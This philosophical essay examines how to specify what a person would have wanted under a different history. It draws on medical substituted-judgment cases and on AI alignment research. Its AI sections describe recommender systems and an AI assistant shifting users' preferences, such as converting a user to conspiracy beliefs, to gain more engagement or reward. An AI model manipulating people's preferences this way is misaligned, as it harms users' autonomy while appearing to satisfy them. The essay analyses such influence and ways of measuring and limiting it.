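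The pressures an interpreter overlooks are likely to be the ones he grew up with. Suppose he removes the elders and gives Hanna a childhood in town. The law there makes her attend school until sixteen, her friends tease anyone who fails an exam, and her father goes quiet for days when she talks about leaving early. If she then wants to go to college, the interpreter may believe he has found what she wants when nobody pushes her, although people have still pushed her, just in a different direction.

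It is more practical for him to remove particular acts, and give a reason for each, than to balance the pressures so that her father would be equally disappointed whether she studied or stayed at home. Few families are like that, and a child whose parents cared equally about every option might conclude that they did not care about any of them. He might remove the lie about the savings because it was a fraud, and the order to stop speaking to people who leave because he thinks it wrongs them. He would keep the prayers, the early mornings and her mother's wish to have her nearby. A reader who thinks the mother's wish was also unfair pressure can then see where to disagree.

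## Deciding how much of the person's past to change

An interpreter who decides to remove the threat of shunning from Hanna's past must also choose when the change begins. If he removes the threat from last year onward, she has still lived under it for twenty-nine years. If he removes it from birth, thirty years of different experience may produce a woman her own sister would not recognise. An earlier, larger change removes more of the threat's influence, but it is also more likely to describe someone other than Hanna.

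### One change, three dates

Suppose Hanna has an aunt in town who would gladly have taken her in, and her parents would have agreed, so nobody would have shunned her for going. The answers below are again assumed.

| Hanna moves to her aunt's | Years replaced | What she keeps from her actual life | What she wants now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1 | Her faith, her friends and her habit of obeying the elders | No further schooling |
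| At 14 | 16 | Her childhood, her faith and her closeness to her mother | To train as a nurse near the farm |
| At birth | 30 | Her genes | To study engineering abroad |

The woman who moved last year is clearly Hanna, but she brought the elders' teaching with her, so the interpreter can't learn from her answer whether she would be indifferent to school without it. The elders didn't influence the wish to study engineering, but the woman who has that wish has never milked a cow, and her aunt has had thirty years to influence her instead.

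The date should depend on which influence the interpreter has reason to doubt, not on whether it lies in the middle, as the move at fourteen does. A workable rule is to go back to just before the doubtful influence began, and no further. If he is worried about the lie about Hanna's savings, he can leave her life unchanged until her first wage, at fifteen. If he doubts her turn against books at fourteen, he has to start just before that. If talk of shunning has frightened her since she was three, he has to start there. This rule is close to Lewis's advice to preserve an exact match with actual events over as much of history as possible, and it keeps as much of Hanna as the question allows.

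The rule is less useful for influences that begin in infancy, such as a family's religion. It doesn't help at all with someone who has never been able to form the kind of preference in question, because there is no earlier point to return to. Two American courts had to decide about medical treatment for men in that position.

### Deciding as the patient would have decided

*Substituted judgment* is the legal standard under which a surrogate, who decides for a patient, should make the decision the patient would have made if competent to make it. Toomey (2024) writes in *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making* that the law will probably instruct anyone deciding for a person with dementia to follow this standard. Clinicians use it too. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) think that most clinical ethicists have at some point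 wondered what a patient would say "if we could talk to them right now".

*Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?* (Frolik, 2007) traces the substituted judgment standard to an English case of 1816, *Ex parte Whitbread*. The court let a guardian give some of a mentally incapacitated person's surplus income to needy relatives, on the grounds that the person would have done so if they had been of sound mind. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) recounts how courts later extended the idea to people who had never been of sound mind, and then from property to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment. For people who had never been competent, the only evidence of what they would have decided was what a reasonable person would do.

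Broström also points out that "if competent" leaves most of the imagined situation open, including how competent the patient is and what beliefs, values and mood they have. A surrogate could imagine the patient at their last competent moment, at the height of their powers, or under better conditions than they ever had. The first two are times in the patient's actual life, so they require only a change late in the patient's history. Neither time exists for someone who was never competent.

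### Saikewicz: a competent man choosing for an incompetent one

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of about two years and eight months, and communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors found that he had a form of leukemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of a remission that would probably last two to thirteen months. Even at the top of both ranges, this averages only about five months of remission across all patients treated. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, in little or no pain.

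A probate judge ordered that doctors should not give Saikewicz chemotherapy, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the order in July 1976. Saikewicz died that September. Liacos (1977) later set out the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*. The court held that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". It thus imagined a man who could weigh the options but knew that the person undergoing the treatment would not understand it. The court gave Saikewicz the ability to choose and left the rest of his situation unchanged. The man it imagined resembles Railton's adviser, who considers what to want for himself if he were in the condition of his less informed self.

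This is why the court discounted the choices of other patients. The probate judge had found that most people with leukemia who can make an informed choice accept chemotherapy. Liacos agreed that what most people do can be important evidence if their situation is similar in the ways that matter. He contrasted Saikewicz with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey whose brain damage had left her permanently unconscious and dependent on a respirator. Anyone with such brain damage would be in much the same state, so it was reasonable to give some weight to how most people would respond to it. But most leukemia patients know why the treatment hurts and what they may gain from it. Saikewicz's court-appointed guardian observed that hope makes the pain tolerable for them. Saikewicz would have had the pain without that hope, so the majority's choice had "no direct bearing" on his.

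The court then described a fairer comparison, in effect replacing one reference class with another. Suppose people are told only that someone will do something painful to them that they have never experienced. They will have to go to a strange place, where staff may restrain them for long periods, and the benefit involves ideas of time and death that they cannot grasp. Would most of them agree? The court cited no survey of this question, though many people would probably refuse. Liacos added that even this comparison comes close to asking what a reasonable person would do, whereas the main aim was to find out what this particular man wanted and needed.

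The probate judge had listed two considerations in favour of chemotherapy and six against. The higher court accepted most of them but reinterpreted some.

| Consideration | Direction | How the higher court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Most patients accept treatment | For | Relevant only after allowing for his inability to understand |
| He might live longer | For | Counts as much for him as for anyone else |
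| His age | Against | Relevant because older patients tolerate the drugs less well |
| Side effects | Against | Anyone would weigh them |
| Low chance of remission | Against | Anyone would weigh it |
| Certain, immediate suffering | Against | Anyone would weigh it |
| He could not cooperate | Against | Particular to him, and essential to the judgment |
| His "quality of life" even after remission | Against | Acceptable only if it means pain and disorientation caused by treatment |

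His inability to cooperate mattered for practical reasons. He might have needed drugs through a vein for twelve or twenty-four hours a day, for up to five days. He was physically strong and would not have known why the tubes were there, so doctors expected to have to restrain him, which would have frightened him and could have led to pneumonia. On quality of life, the court firmly rejected any suggestion that his disability made his life worth less.

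The court's account of what chemotherapy would be like for Saikewicz is careful and convincing, but it doesn't establish how a competent Saikewicz would have weighed fear and pain against a chance of several more months. Some competent people would accept the fear and pain for a smaller chance, and nothing in his life indicated whether he would have been one of them. Liacos conceded that the court might have to rely more on "objective criteria" than it would for someone with a known history. In a footnote, the court quoted the legal scholar John Robertson, who would fill such a gap with the preferences of a reasonable, competent person in the patient's situation. The court more or less did this, although it described the result as based on Saikewicz's "actual interests and preferences".

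It also instructed that, in later cases, the patient's court-appointed representative should present every reasonable argument for treatment, and doctors must treat if the judge is still not satisfied that the patient would have refused. The default is therefore to prolong life when a surrogate cannot answer the hypothetical question.

### Storar and Brother Fox: a question rejected and a question answered

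Four years later, the New York Court of Appeals decided two cases in one opinion. One concerned John Storar, who was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. He was losing blood and needed a transfusion of two units every eight to fifteen days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, asked the state facility where he lived to stop the transfusions. She could see that he disliked them and believed he would want them to end. Two lower courts agreed with her.

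The Court of Appeals, however, called it "unrealistic" to try to determine what Storar would want if he were competent (Wachtler, 1981, *Eichner v. Dillon*). Wachtler quoted an expert witness who had compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court treated Storar as an infant instead. Under New York law, a parent may consent to treatment for a child but may not refuse treatment that would save the child's life, however good the parent's intentions. The transfusions could not cure Storar's cancer, but the court accepted a comparison with food because they prevented an earlier death from another cause. They did not cause excessive pain, and after them he had the energy to feed himself, shower, walk and run. The court therefore held that the facility should have had permission to continue the transfusions, though Storar had died by then.

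A court that asked only what would be best for each man could reasonably have reached the opposite results in *Saikewicz* and *Storar*. Chemotherapy would have made Saikewicz much sicker at once, while each transfusion gave Storar back some of his usual life. The difference in results therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to the courts' views about counterfactuals.

Judge Jones, who dissented in part, would have let the lower courts' decision stand. He pointed to their findings that staff had recently needed to tie down Storar's arm to stop him pulling out the needle, and that Storar seldom left his room once the transfusions began. The lower courts had also found that his mother was closer than anyone to feeling what he felt. These facts are about Storar as he actually was, so using them doesn't require imagining him as competent. They are good evidence that he hated the procedure,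 but weaker evidence about whether he would rather have died sooner. His mother testified that she could not tell whether he wanted to live, and that nobody had explained to her what might happen if the transfusions stopped.

The other patient was Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order. During a hernia operation in October 1979 his heart stopped, and the resulting brain damage left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. In 1976 his community had formally discussed the Quinlan case, and he had said that he would not want any of this "extraordinary business" done for him in such circumstances. He said much the same only a couple of months before he last went into hospital. The court required clear and convincing evidence, the highest standard in civil cases, and found that his statements met it. They were solemn and repeated, they fitted his religious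 beliefs, and he had ended up in the condition he had discussed. The court concluded that he had made the decision himself while competent, so it did not have to speculate. It did not decide whether someone else could have made the decision for him if he had said nothing.

Even this clear case becomes puzzling if we take "if he were competent" literally. The philosopher Edward Wierenga noted that a competent Brother Fox would be conscious, and so would not be in the hopeless state for which he had rejected a respirator. Nagasawa, in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*, repairs the standard by separating the person who chooses from the situation he chooses for. In the nearest possible world where Brother Fox can decide, he considers his unconscious self in the actual world and agrees that doctors should remove the respirator. His history has to change only from the operation onward, since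 he was competent until then.

Nagasawa argues that this repair fails for Storar. To find out what Storar would have chosen, we have to find the nearest world in which he is competent. That world might differ from ours in its laws of nature or in some ordinary fact, and Nagasawa sees no basis for saying which. Even if we found it, we would have no evidence of what Storar chooses there, because he never made a reasoned decision in his actual life. There might also be two equally near worlds, one where he accepts the transfusions and one where he refuses them. In that case, on Lewis's rule, neither "he would accept" nor "he would refuse" is true. Asking what an average person would choose doesn't help, because we don't know that a competent Storar would have been average.

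The lack of evidence is the more serious of these problems. It is easy to describe a world in which Storar's brain developed normally and he grew up at home with his mother, but nobody knows what he would have come to care about after fifty years of such different experience. The snow comparison is also less decisive than it sounds because, as Wierenga observed, a snowy summer is not a contradiction and would still be summer. The expert could have said more simply that nothing anyone knew about Storar would help answer the question.

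### Whether it would still be the same person

Even with perfect evidence, we could still doubt whether a competent Storar would be John Storar at all. Some changes may be so large that no life containing them could have been the subject's own, in which case D(S, H) has no answer.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses a closely related limit on interpreters. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed comparing how well off two people are by imagining oneself in each position, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and asking which position one would prefer. Adler objects that some traits may be impossible for the person doing the imagining. In his example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. She could have been a monarch or a playwright, and Adler thinks she could have been male. But if people could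 not have been born at a very different time, she could not have had an affair with Julius Caesar or written *Hamlet*, so she would be choosing between two lives she could not have lived.

Adler considers several ways out for her:

- *Leave out the impossible traits.* Sue could take on only those parts of Cleopatra's life that she could have had. But what she leaves out may be what made that life good or bad.
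- *Imagine it as an actor would.* Sue can think "I am Cleopatra" without believing that Sue Dean could have been Cleopatra. But this is fiction, and people want different things from fiction. She might prefer a contented life as an accountant to one of addiction and violent death, yet find the second a better story.
- *Forget who she is.* If Sue didn't know her own name or birth date, she could treat both lives as real possibilities. But she would also lose facts about herself that she needs for an informed preference, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her.

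Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. Sue can care about Cleopatra and ask which outcome she would prefer for Cleopatra's sake, and she doesn't have to become Cleopatra to do so. An interpreter can do the same for Hanna without pretending to have grown up on a farm. But the preference he forms out of concern for her is closer to a view about what is good for her than to a report of what she would have wanted.

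Adler's argument is about the interpreter, but the same limit applies to the subject. Whether Hanna could have had the life that began at her aunt's house depends on what is essential to a person. If her genes or the circumstances of her birth are essential, a baby who went to the aunt on her first day would still be Hanna, but a daughter born to the schoolteacher would not. Adler also mentions what he calls Psychological Essentialism, the view that a person could not have had a radically different series of perceptions, memories and experiences. On that view, the baby at the aunt's house would probably have grown into someone else. The move at 14 is harder to classify, because it keeps her first fourteen years and changes the next sixteen. With last year's move, she would still be Hanna on any of these views.

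Philosophers have not settled which view is right, but an interpreter can often avoid the dispute by choosing a later date. Showing that the woman at the aunt's house would be Hanna is also not enough, because she might have the same genes as the actual Hanna but none of her friendships, memories or plans. That woman's wish to study engineering would then be a poor reason to enrol the actual Hanna in an engineering course, even if it is, strictly speaking, what Hanna would have wanted.

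### The life the patient endorsed

One way to avoid these problems is to change nothing in the past. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) propose the *endorsed life* interpretation, under which surrogates should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued while competent. On this view, asking what the patient would have chosen is still a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values, but the answer doesn't determine which option is right.

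The two approaches differ when a patient tended to choose badly by their own standards. Suppose an unconscious woman needs intravenous antibiotics but always refused needles, and would refuse again if she were competent. For Phillips and Wendler, the decision depends on why she refused. If her religion forbids piercing the body, the surrogate should refuse too. If she was afraid of needles, and regretted the fear and thought it baseless but could never overcome it, her past refusals give no reason to withhold the drug. Similarly, suppose a man ignored his family's interests whenever a medical decision made him angry, and apologised every time. The surrogate should consider the family's interests because the man valued them, even though he would probably have ignored them again.

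This approach also leaves the surrogate with less to find out. When several treatments fit the patient's values equally well, there is no hidden correct answer. Phillips and Wendler see no point in predicting which pair of socks an unconscious patient would have picked. They accept that their view assumes the patient is still the same person as before the illness, but they think it extremely rare for brain damage to destroy one person and leave a different person in their place, with a working mind.

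If Hanna had a stroke tomorrow, this would be a good guide for her doctors. Her sister could tell them about her faith, her closeness to her mother and her dislike of fuss without imagining a different childhood for her. The guide is much less useful for judging whether she would have wanted schooling if she had grown up without the elders' threats. Suppose again that she turned against books at fourteen, and that as an adult she sincerely values a life without them. Phillips and Wendler tell surrogates to follow the values people hold as competent adults and to drop those they have abandoned, but offer no test for whether pressure produced the adult values. Hanna's regret would make a difference, as it did with the needles, but someone thoroughly influenced by the elders would have no regrets.

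Saikewicz and Storar present the opposite difficulty, because neither had formed a view of how his life should go. Phillips and Wendler say that their approach is for adults who were once competent, and that people who never were need a separate analysis. Storar did have likes and dislikes. He enjoyed his walks, stole cigarette butts and tried to eat them, and fought the needle. But the approach depends on what a patient thought of his own fears, and Storar had no opinion about whether his fear of the needle was reasonable.

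Broström suggests that asking what such a patient would have wanted may also be a way of showing respect, because it recognises that the patient has a point of view different from one's own. If so, a surrogate who asks sincerely does no moral harm merely by getting the answer wrong. This may comfort a family after a death, but it would not have helped Mrs Storar decide whether to ask for the transfusions to stop. She could report what seemed to frighten her son and what he still enjoyed, and the doctors could explain what stopping would do to him. A decision made on that basis would be about his comfort and his good, and calling it that would be more honest than presenting it as the choice he would have made.

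## Specifying the history when an AI system shapes preferences

An AI system can change a person's wishes in the process of working out what they are, which the relatives and judges in these cases did not do. A news app learns what its users want from what they click, and what it shows them affects what they click next. Suppose Hanna's sister has used such an app for five weeks and now mostly opens short articles. Her clicks are good evidence that she wants short articles today. But she might have wanted them anyway, or come to want them because the app kept putting them at the top.

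A system designed to satisfy its users can score well by finding what they want or by changing them until they want what it offers. To tell these apart, the designer needs a reference history in which the system did not influence the user. It is easy to say when that history should diverge from the actual one. Under the rule of going back to just before the doubtful influence began, the sister's reference history should match her actual life until the day she installed the app. It is much harder to say what she should read from then on.

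### Growing up farther together

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a far more capable AI should serve humankind by acting on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It should do so only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree.

"Knew more" works much as it does in full-information accounts. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. "Grown up farther together" adds a history that starts from the present rather than from childhood, in which people continue to mature in one another's company rather than alone. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Hanna would learn about the missing savings and have years to talk it over. What she came to want might depend on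 whether she talked mostly to elders, teachers or women who had left the farm.

The AI would not have to include every social influence. For example, it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television. Yudkowsky would decide what to include by extending people's wishes in the way they themselves would wish. This lets Hanna help choose her own reference history, but, as with Geuss's optimal conditions, she would use standards she acquired on the farm.

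Yudkowsky also suggested three rough measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Hanna's wish to keep her wages is a short distance from what she wants now, since she would readily agree to it once she saw the accounts. The wish to study engineering abroad, which she had in the life at her aunt's house, might make no sense to her. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. He would let an AI go further, but more readily to prevent things than to bring them about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow,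 the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. An interpreter could apply the same asymmetry to Hanna, since a remote reference history is a better reason to keep a college place open for her than to enrol her.

Yudkowsky described the procedure for extending a person's wishes only as "something complicated". Later researchers needed a baseline that they could actually compute.

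### Natural preference shifts

By 2022, companies such as YouTube and Meta were using reinforcement learning for recommendations, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that this gives the system an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Engagement figures would not reveal the problem, because a system could overwrite someone's preferences completely and still score well as long as she kept clicking.

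Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted to know how preferences would have changed "naturally". Ideally, they would have compared the actual user with an "omniscient" one, who could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substituted a recommender that picks items at random. *Natural preference shifts* are the changes in a user's preferences that would occur with this random recommender, which they also describe as approximating having no recommender.

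These are three different reference histories. An omniscient sister would have compared every article. With no recommender, she might have bought a newspaper or gone for a walk. With a random feed, she would have scrolled past football results from towns she had never heard of. A good reason to use the random feed is that it stops the company from steering her, but it may poorly approximate either of the other two histories.

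To measure the system's influence, Carroll and colleagues took the items a user chose under the system and valued them twice, once by the preferences she had developed and once by those she would have had with the random feed. If she values an article at 8 but would have valued it at 3 with the random feed, the article adds 5 to the measured shift.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each preference was a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and all the users started near 130 degrees. The simulation made users' choices more predictable around two other bearings, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the whole run. The researchers then trained both again with extra reward for items that users would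 also have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have had with a random feed.

| Value of users' choices, judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Immediate, adjusted | Long-run, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

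The unadjusted long-run recommender got the most engagement, but it drove users into one narrow region. Their choices there had negative value when judged by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The adjustment largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

The improvement in the last two rows is expected because the adjusted recommenders were rewarded for exactly those quantities. It shows that designers can train a system to stay near a chosen baseline, but not that the baseline is a good one. The simulated users' preferences also drifted under the random feed, in the opposite direction to where both unadjusted recommenders pushed them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender.

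Nobody can look up real users' true preferences, so a repeat of the long-run test used a model that had learned only from users' past choices. Summed over the three measures, the adjusted recommender's true score was 15.52 and the unadjusted one's was 3.36. The model ranked them correctly but estimated the unadjusted one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value. That error would be serious for anyone who wanted to set a numerical limit on influence.

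### When the reward function itself changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the problem to AI systems in general. In the standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP), a system in state s takes an action a that leads to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function gives the value of that step. In a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value the person gives the step when in state of mind θ, so the same step can be worth −100 to someone before a change of mind and 100 after it.

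In their main example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a believer and values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system adds up the value Bob assigns to each of three steps at the time. Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him.

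Diana's case has the same numbers. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, but she is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on the numbers can handle both cases correctly.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system with an *inaction policy*, under which it does nothing. The system influences a person if it makes any sequence of states of mind more or less likely than it would have been under inaction. They then compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation the system should maximise.

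| Notion | Evaluations that count | Uses the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | No |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | No |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No |
| Privileged reward | Those of one favoured state of mind | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Yes |
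| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not influence them | Yes |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal under privileged reward. It uses an idealised hypothetical standpoint rather than life without the system. They doubt that anyone could reach such a standpoint and then report what they want.

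*Natural shifts reward* is the notion closest to what the person would have wanted. It can fail even when the system correctly predicts those preferences, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Without the AI system, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without it will therefore push him to become a poet, and will keep encouraging him even after he has come to hate being one and lost the ambition. This notion also gives the system no reason to help someone develop better preferences than they would have formed alone.

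*Constrained real-time reward* prevents this by forbidding any influence on how the person's evaluations develop. But in most of the examples, the system can then do nothing useful. In Diana's case, this means she stays on the couch.

*ParetoUD*, named for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", allows influence if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as inaction. It works for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that remaining undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's preferences in his two states of mind have nothing in common, so the system has to leave him alone. That seems right for Bob, but Diana's preferences conflict in the same way, so the system can't help her either.

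All three notions also require a definition of inaction. A trainer can keep quiet, but a news app has to show something. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers who study how platforms amplify content disagree about the baseline. Perhaps the most common choice is a feed with the newest items first, but others have used random recommendations, a different recommender or no platform at all.

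### A limit on the shift

Instead of forbidding influence, one can set a limit on it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, but that a system should not cause too much of it or cause it too fast. Their *bounded-influence constraint* compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. In slightly simplified notation, the gap at time t is:

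Δ(t) = distance between E[θ_t under π] and E[θ_t under π₀]

Here θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time t, and E is the average over the ways things might go. The system must meet two conditions:

- Δ(t) is at most δ at every step.
- The sum of Δ(t) over all the steps is at most B.

This example uses Hanna's sister and invented numbers. We can measure her taste for long articles by the chance that she opens the long one when the app offers her a long and a short one. That chance starts at 0.50.

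| Week | Under the system | Random feed | Chronological feed | Gap from random | Gap from chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Let δ be 0.20 and B be 0.60. Measured against the random feed, the system exceeds δ in week 5 and also exceeds the total limit B, but it stays within both limits when measured against the chronological feed. The system has the same effect on the sister in both cases, and only π₀ differs.

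The company could defend the chronological feed by saying that people know what "newest first" means and many apps have worked that way. A critic could reply that outlets posting twenty short items a day fill most of that feed, so it also weakens the taste for long articles, and the comparison hides that part of the effect. Both calculations would be correct, and because each has to name a baseline, a regulator who reads the two results can at least see where the company and the critic disagree. The choice of baseline decides the result only for some limits, since the system would fail against both feeds with δ at 0.10 and pass against both with δ at 0.30 and B at 0.80.

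Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open as a normative choice. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for educational systems. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course already reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. Hanna's life on the farm raises a similar problem. Suppose an app showed her where her wages go, and her interest in schooling rose from 0.10 to 0.60. If the baseline is a life in which she still believes the elders' story, the app far exceeds its limit by telling her the truth. Kanwal and Tran separately require that a system not worsen factual errors, and they allow it to help correct them, but a system has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so the app would still violate the limit.

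The formula also has two technical weaknesses. First, Kanwal and Tran present the limit δ as a limit on speed, but it caps the distance from the baseline at each step, not the change since the previous step. If the baseline stayed at 0.45, the sister's taste could fall from 0.65 to 0.25 in one week without exceeding the limit. To control speed, the formula would also need to limit how much her position relative to the baseline can change from week to week. Second, the formula uses averages. If the system were equally likely to leave her at 0.10 or at 0.80, her expected taste would be 0.45, the same as with the chronological feed, and the final gap would be zero. Under the 2024 definition, which compares all the probabilities, this would count as influence.

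### Changes that happen anyway

The sister's taste fell by 0.20 in five weeks, but it would have fallen by 0.05 even with a chronological feed. A company that only compared her taste before and after would blame its ranking for the whole drop. People's answers can also change when no system is trying to keep them engaged.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would give them and their past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs each over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and the order of the patients and their features varied so that people would not remember them. On average, people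 changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain all of this. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle which. The questions may also have influenced the participants, since deciding sixty such cases at a sitting could well help someone form a view. If so, a reference history in which nobody ever asked the questions would differ from one in which researchers asked them but no AI system intervened.

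Comparing large groups of users, one with the system and one with the baseline feed, should average out most of the random variation. It is much harder to tell whether the system changed one person's taste. Suppose the sister's taste is 0.45, the same as it would be with the chronological feed. Over 20 choices, she would still open six or fewer long articles about 13% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.30 or lower. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. If she said that she had started a new job and now reads only on the bus, the company would have an explanation unrelated to its ranking, and the baseline history should include the new job too.

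## Finding evidence of what the person would have wanted

Once an interpreter has chosen a reference history for Hanna, such as one with no threat of shunning from birth onward, he still has to find out what she would have wanted after living it. He can't observe this directly, because nobody can raise her again in town. A company, by contrast, can give ten thousand users a chronological feed and see what they come to read.

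Social scientists face the same obstacle, because they can't observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Paul and Healy's *Transformative Treatments* calls this the fundamental identification problem. Researchers therefore compare the averages of randomly assigned groups, so anyone who wants to know about Hanna still has to infer it from results for other people.

### The counterfactual in a claim about power

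Lukes (2005), in *Power*, needs evidence of this kind for his theory. In the main text, which dates from 1974, he argues that people can exercise power over others by shaping what they want, so that no conflict ever comes into the open. Any claim that A exercised power over B implies what he calls a "relevant counterfactual", namely that B would have thought or acted differently if not for A. If Hanna asks to go to school and the elders refuse, her request shows what she would have done if they had not stopped her. If she has never asked, the interpreter needs indirect grounds for thinking that she would have wanted to go, and must also identify how the elders prevented it.

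The counterfactual needs care when more than one thing kept Hanna at home. Suppose the threat of shunning and her father's illness would each have been enough. Then she would have stayed even if the elders had not threatened her. Lukes still counts the threat as an exercise of power, and he words the counterfactual so that it removes both causes at once. An interpreter who learns that women from milder families also stayed at home should therefore look for a second cause before concluding that the threat did nothing.

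The pluralists, American political scientists who studied power by recording who won open disputes, had already objected to explaining things that do not happen. Nelson Polsby pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives. If outsiders pick out some of these as important when the residents do not, they will probably prejudice the result. Hanna has never gone to college, but she has also never joined the navy, and the interpreter chose to ask about college. Raymond Wolfinger objected that when people don't act as a theory predicts they would if left to themselves, we can't tell whether power stopped them or the theory is wrong.

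Lukes correctly replies that power may have been at work even if we cannot show it, but this doesn't establish that it was. Polsby's objection is easier to meet than Wolfinger's, because Polsby would accept as significant any outcome that many residents wanted and did not get. If several other young women in the community have asked about college, the interpreter did not invent the subject. To answer Wolfinger, the interpreter needs evidence that would look different depending on which explanation is true.

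### Two steel cities

Lukes's best example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson asked why some American cities took so long to treat dirty air as a political issue. After showing that differences in pollution and population could not fully explain the delay, he compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

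One company, US Steel, had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. According to Crenson, US Steel kept air pollution off Gary's agenda for years mainly through its reputation, because people anticipated how it would react. One campaigner recalled that the executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible, and never do anything one way or the other. The campaigner thought an open fight might have accomplished something.

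We can't tell from these two cities alone whether the company or the party mattered, since Gary had both. Crenson therefore also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also generally made the issue less likely to come up, but made it more likely where industry was powerful.

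Lukes recognises that Gary is an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone disputes that breathing poison is bad for people, and informed residents would very plausibly prefer not to, provided that cleaner air did not cost them their jobs. But in a town that depended on one company, people may well have feared that it would. The comparison is also mostly about what the cities did. Gary had its own anti-pollution campaigners, so some residents wanted clean air and could not get it. The thirteen-year gap is good evidence that US Steel kept that wish from having any effect, but weaker evidence that the company stopped people from having it. Crenson does think, though, that local institutions can influence what people choose to care about.

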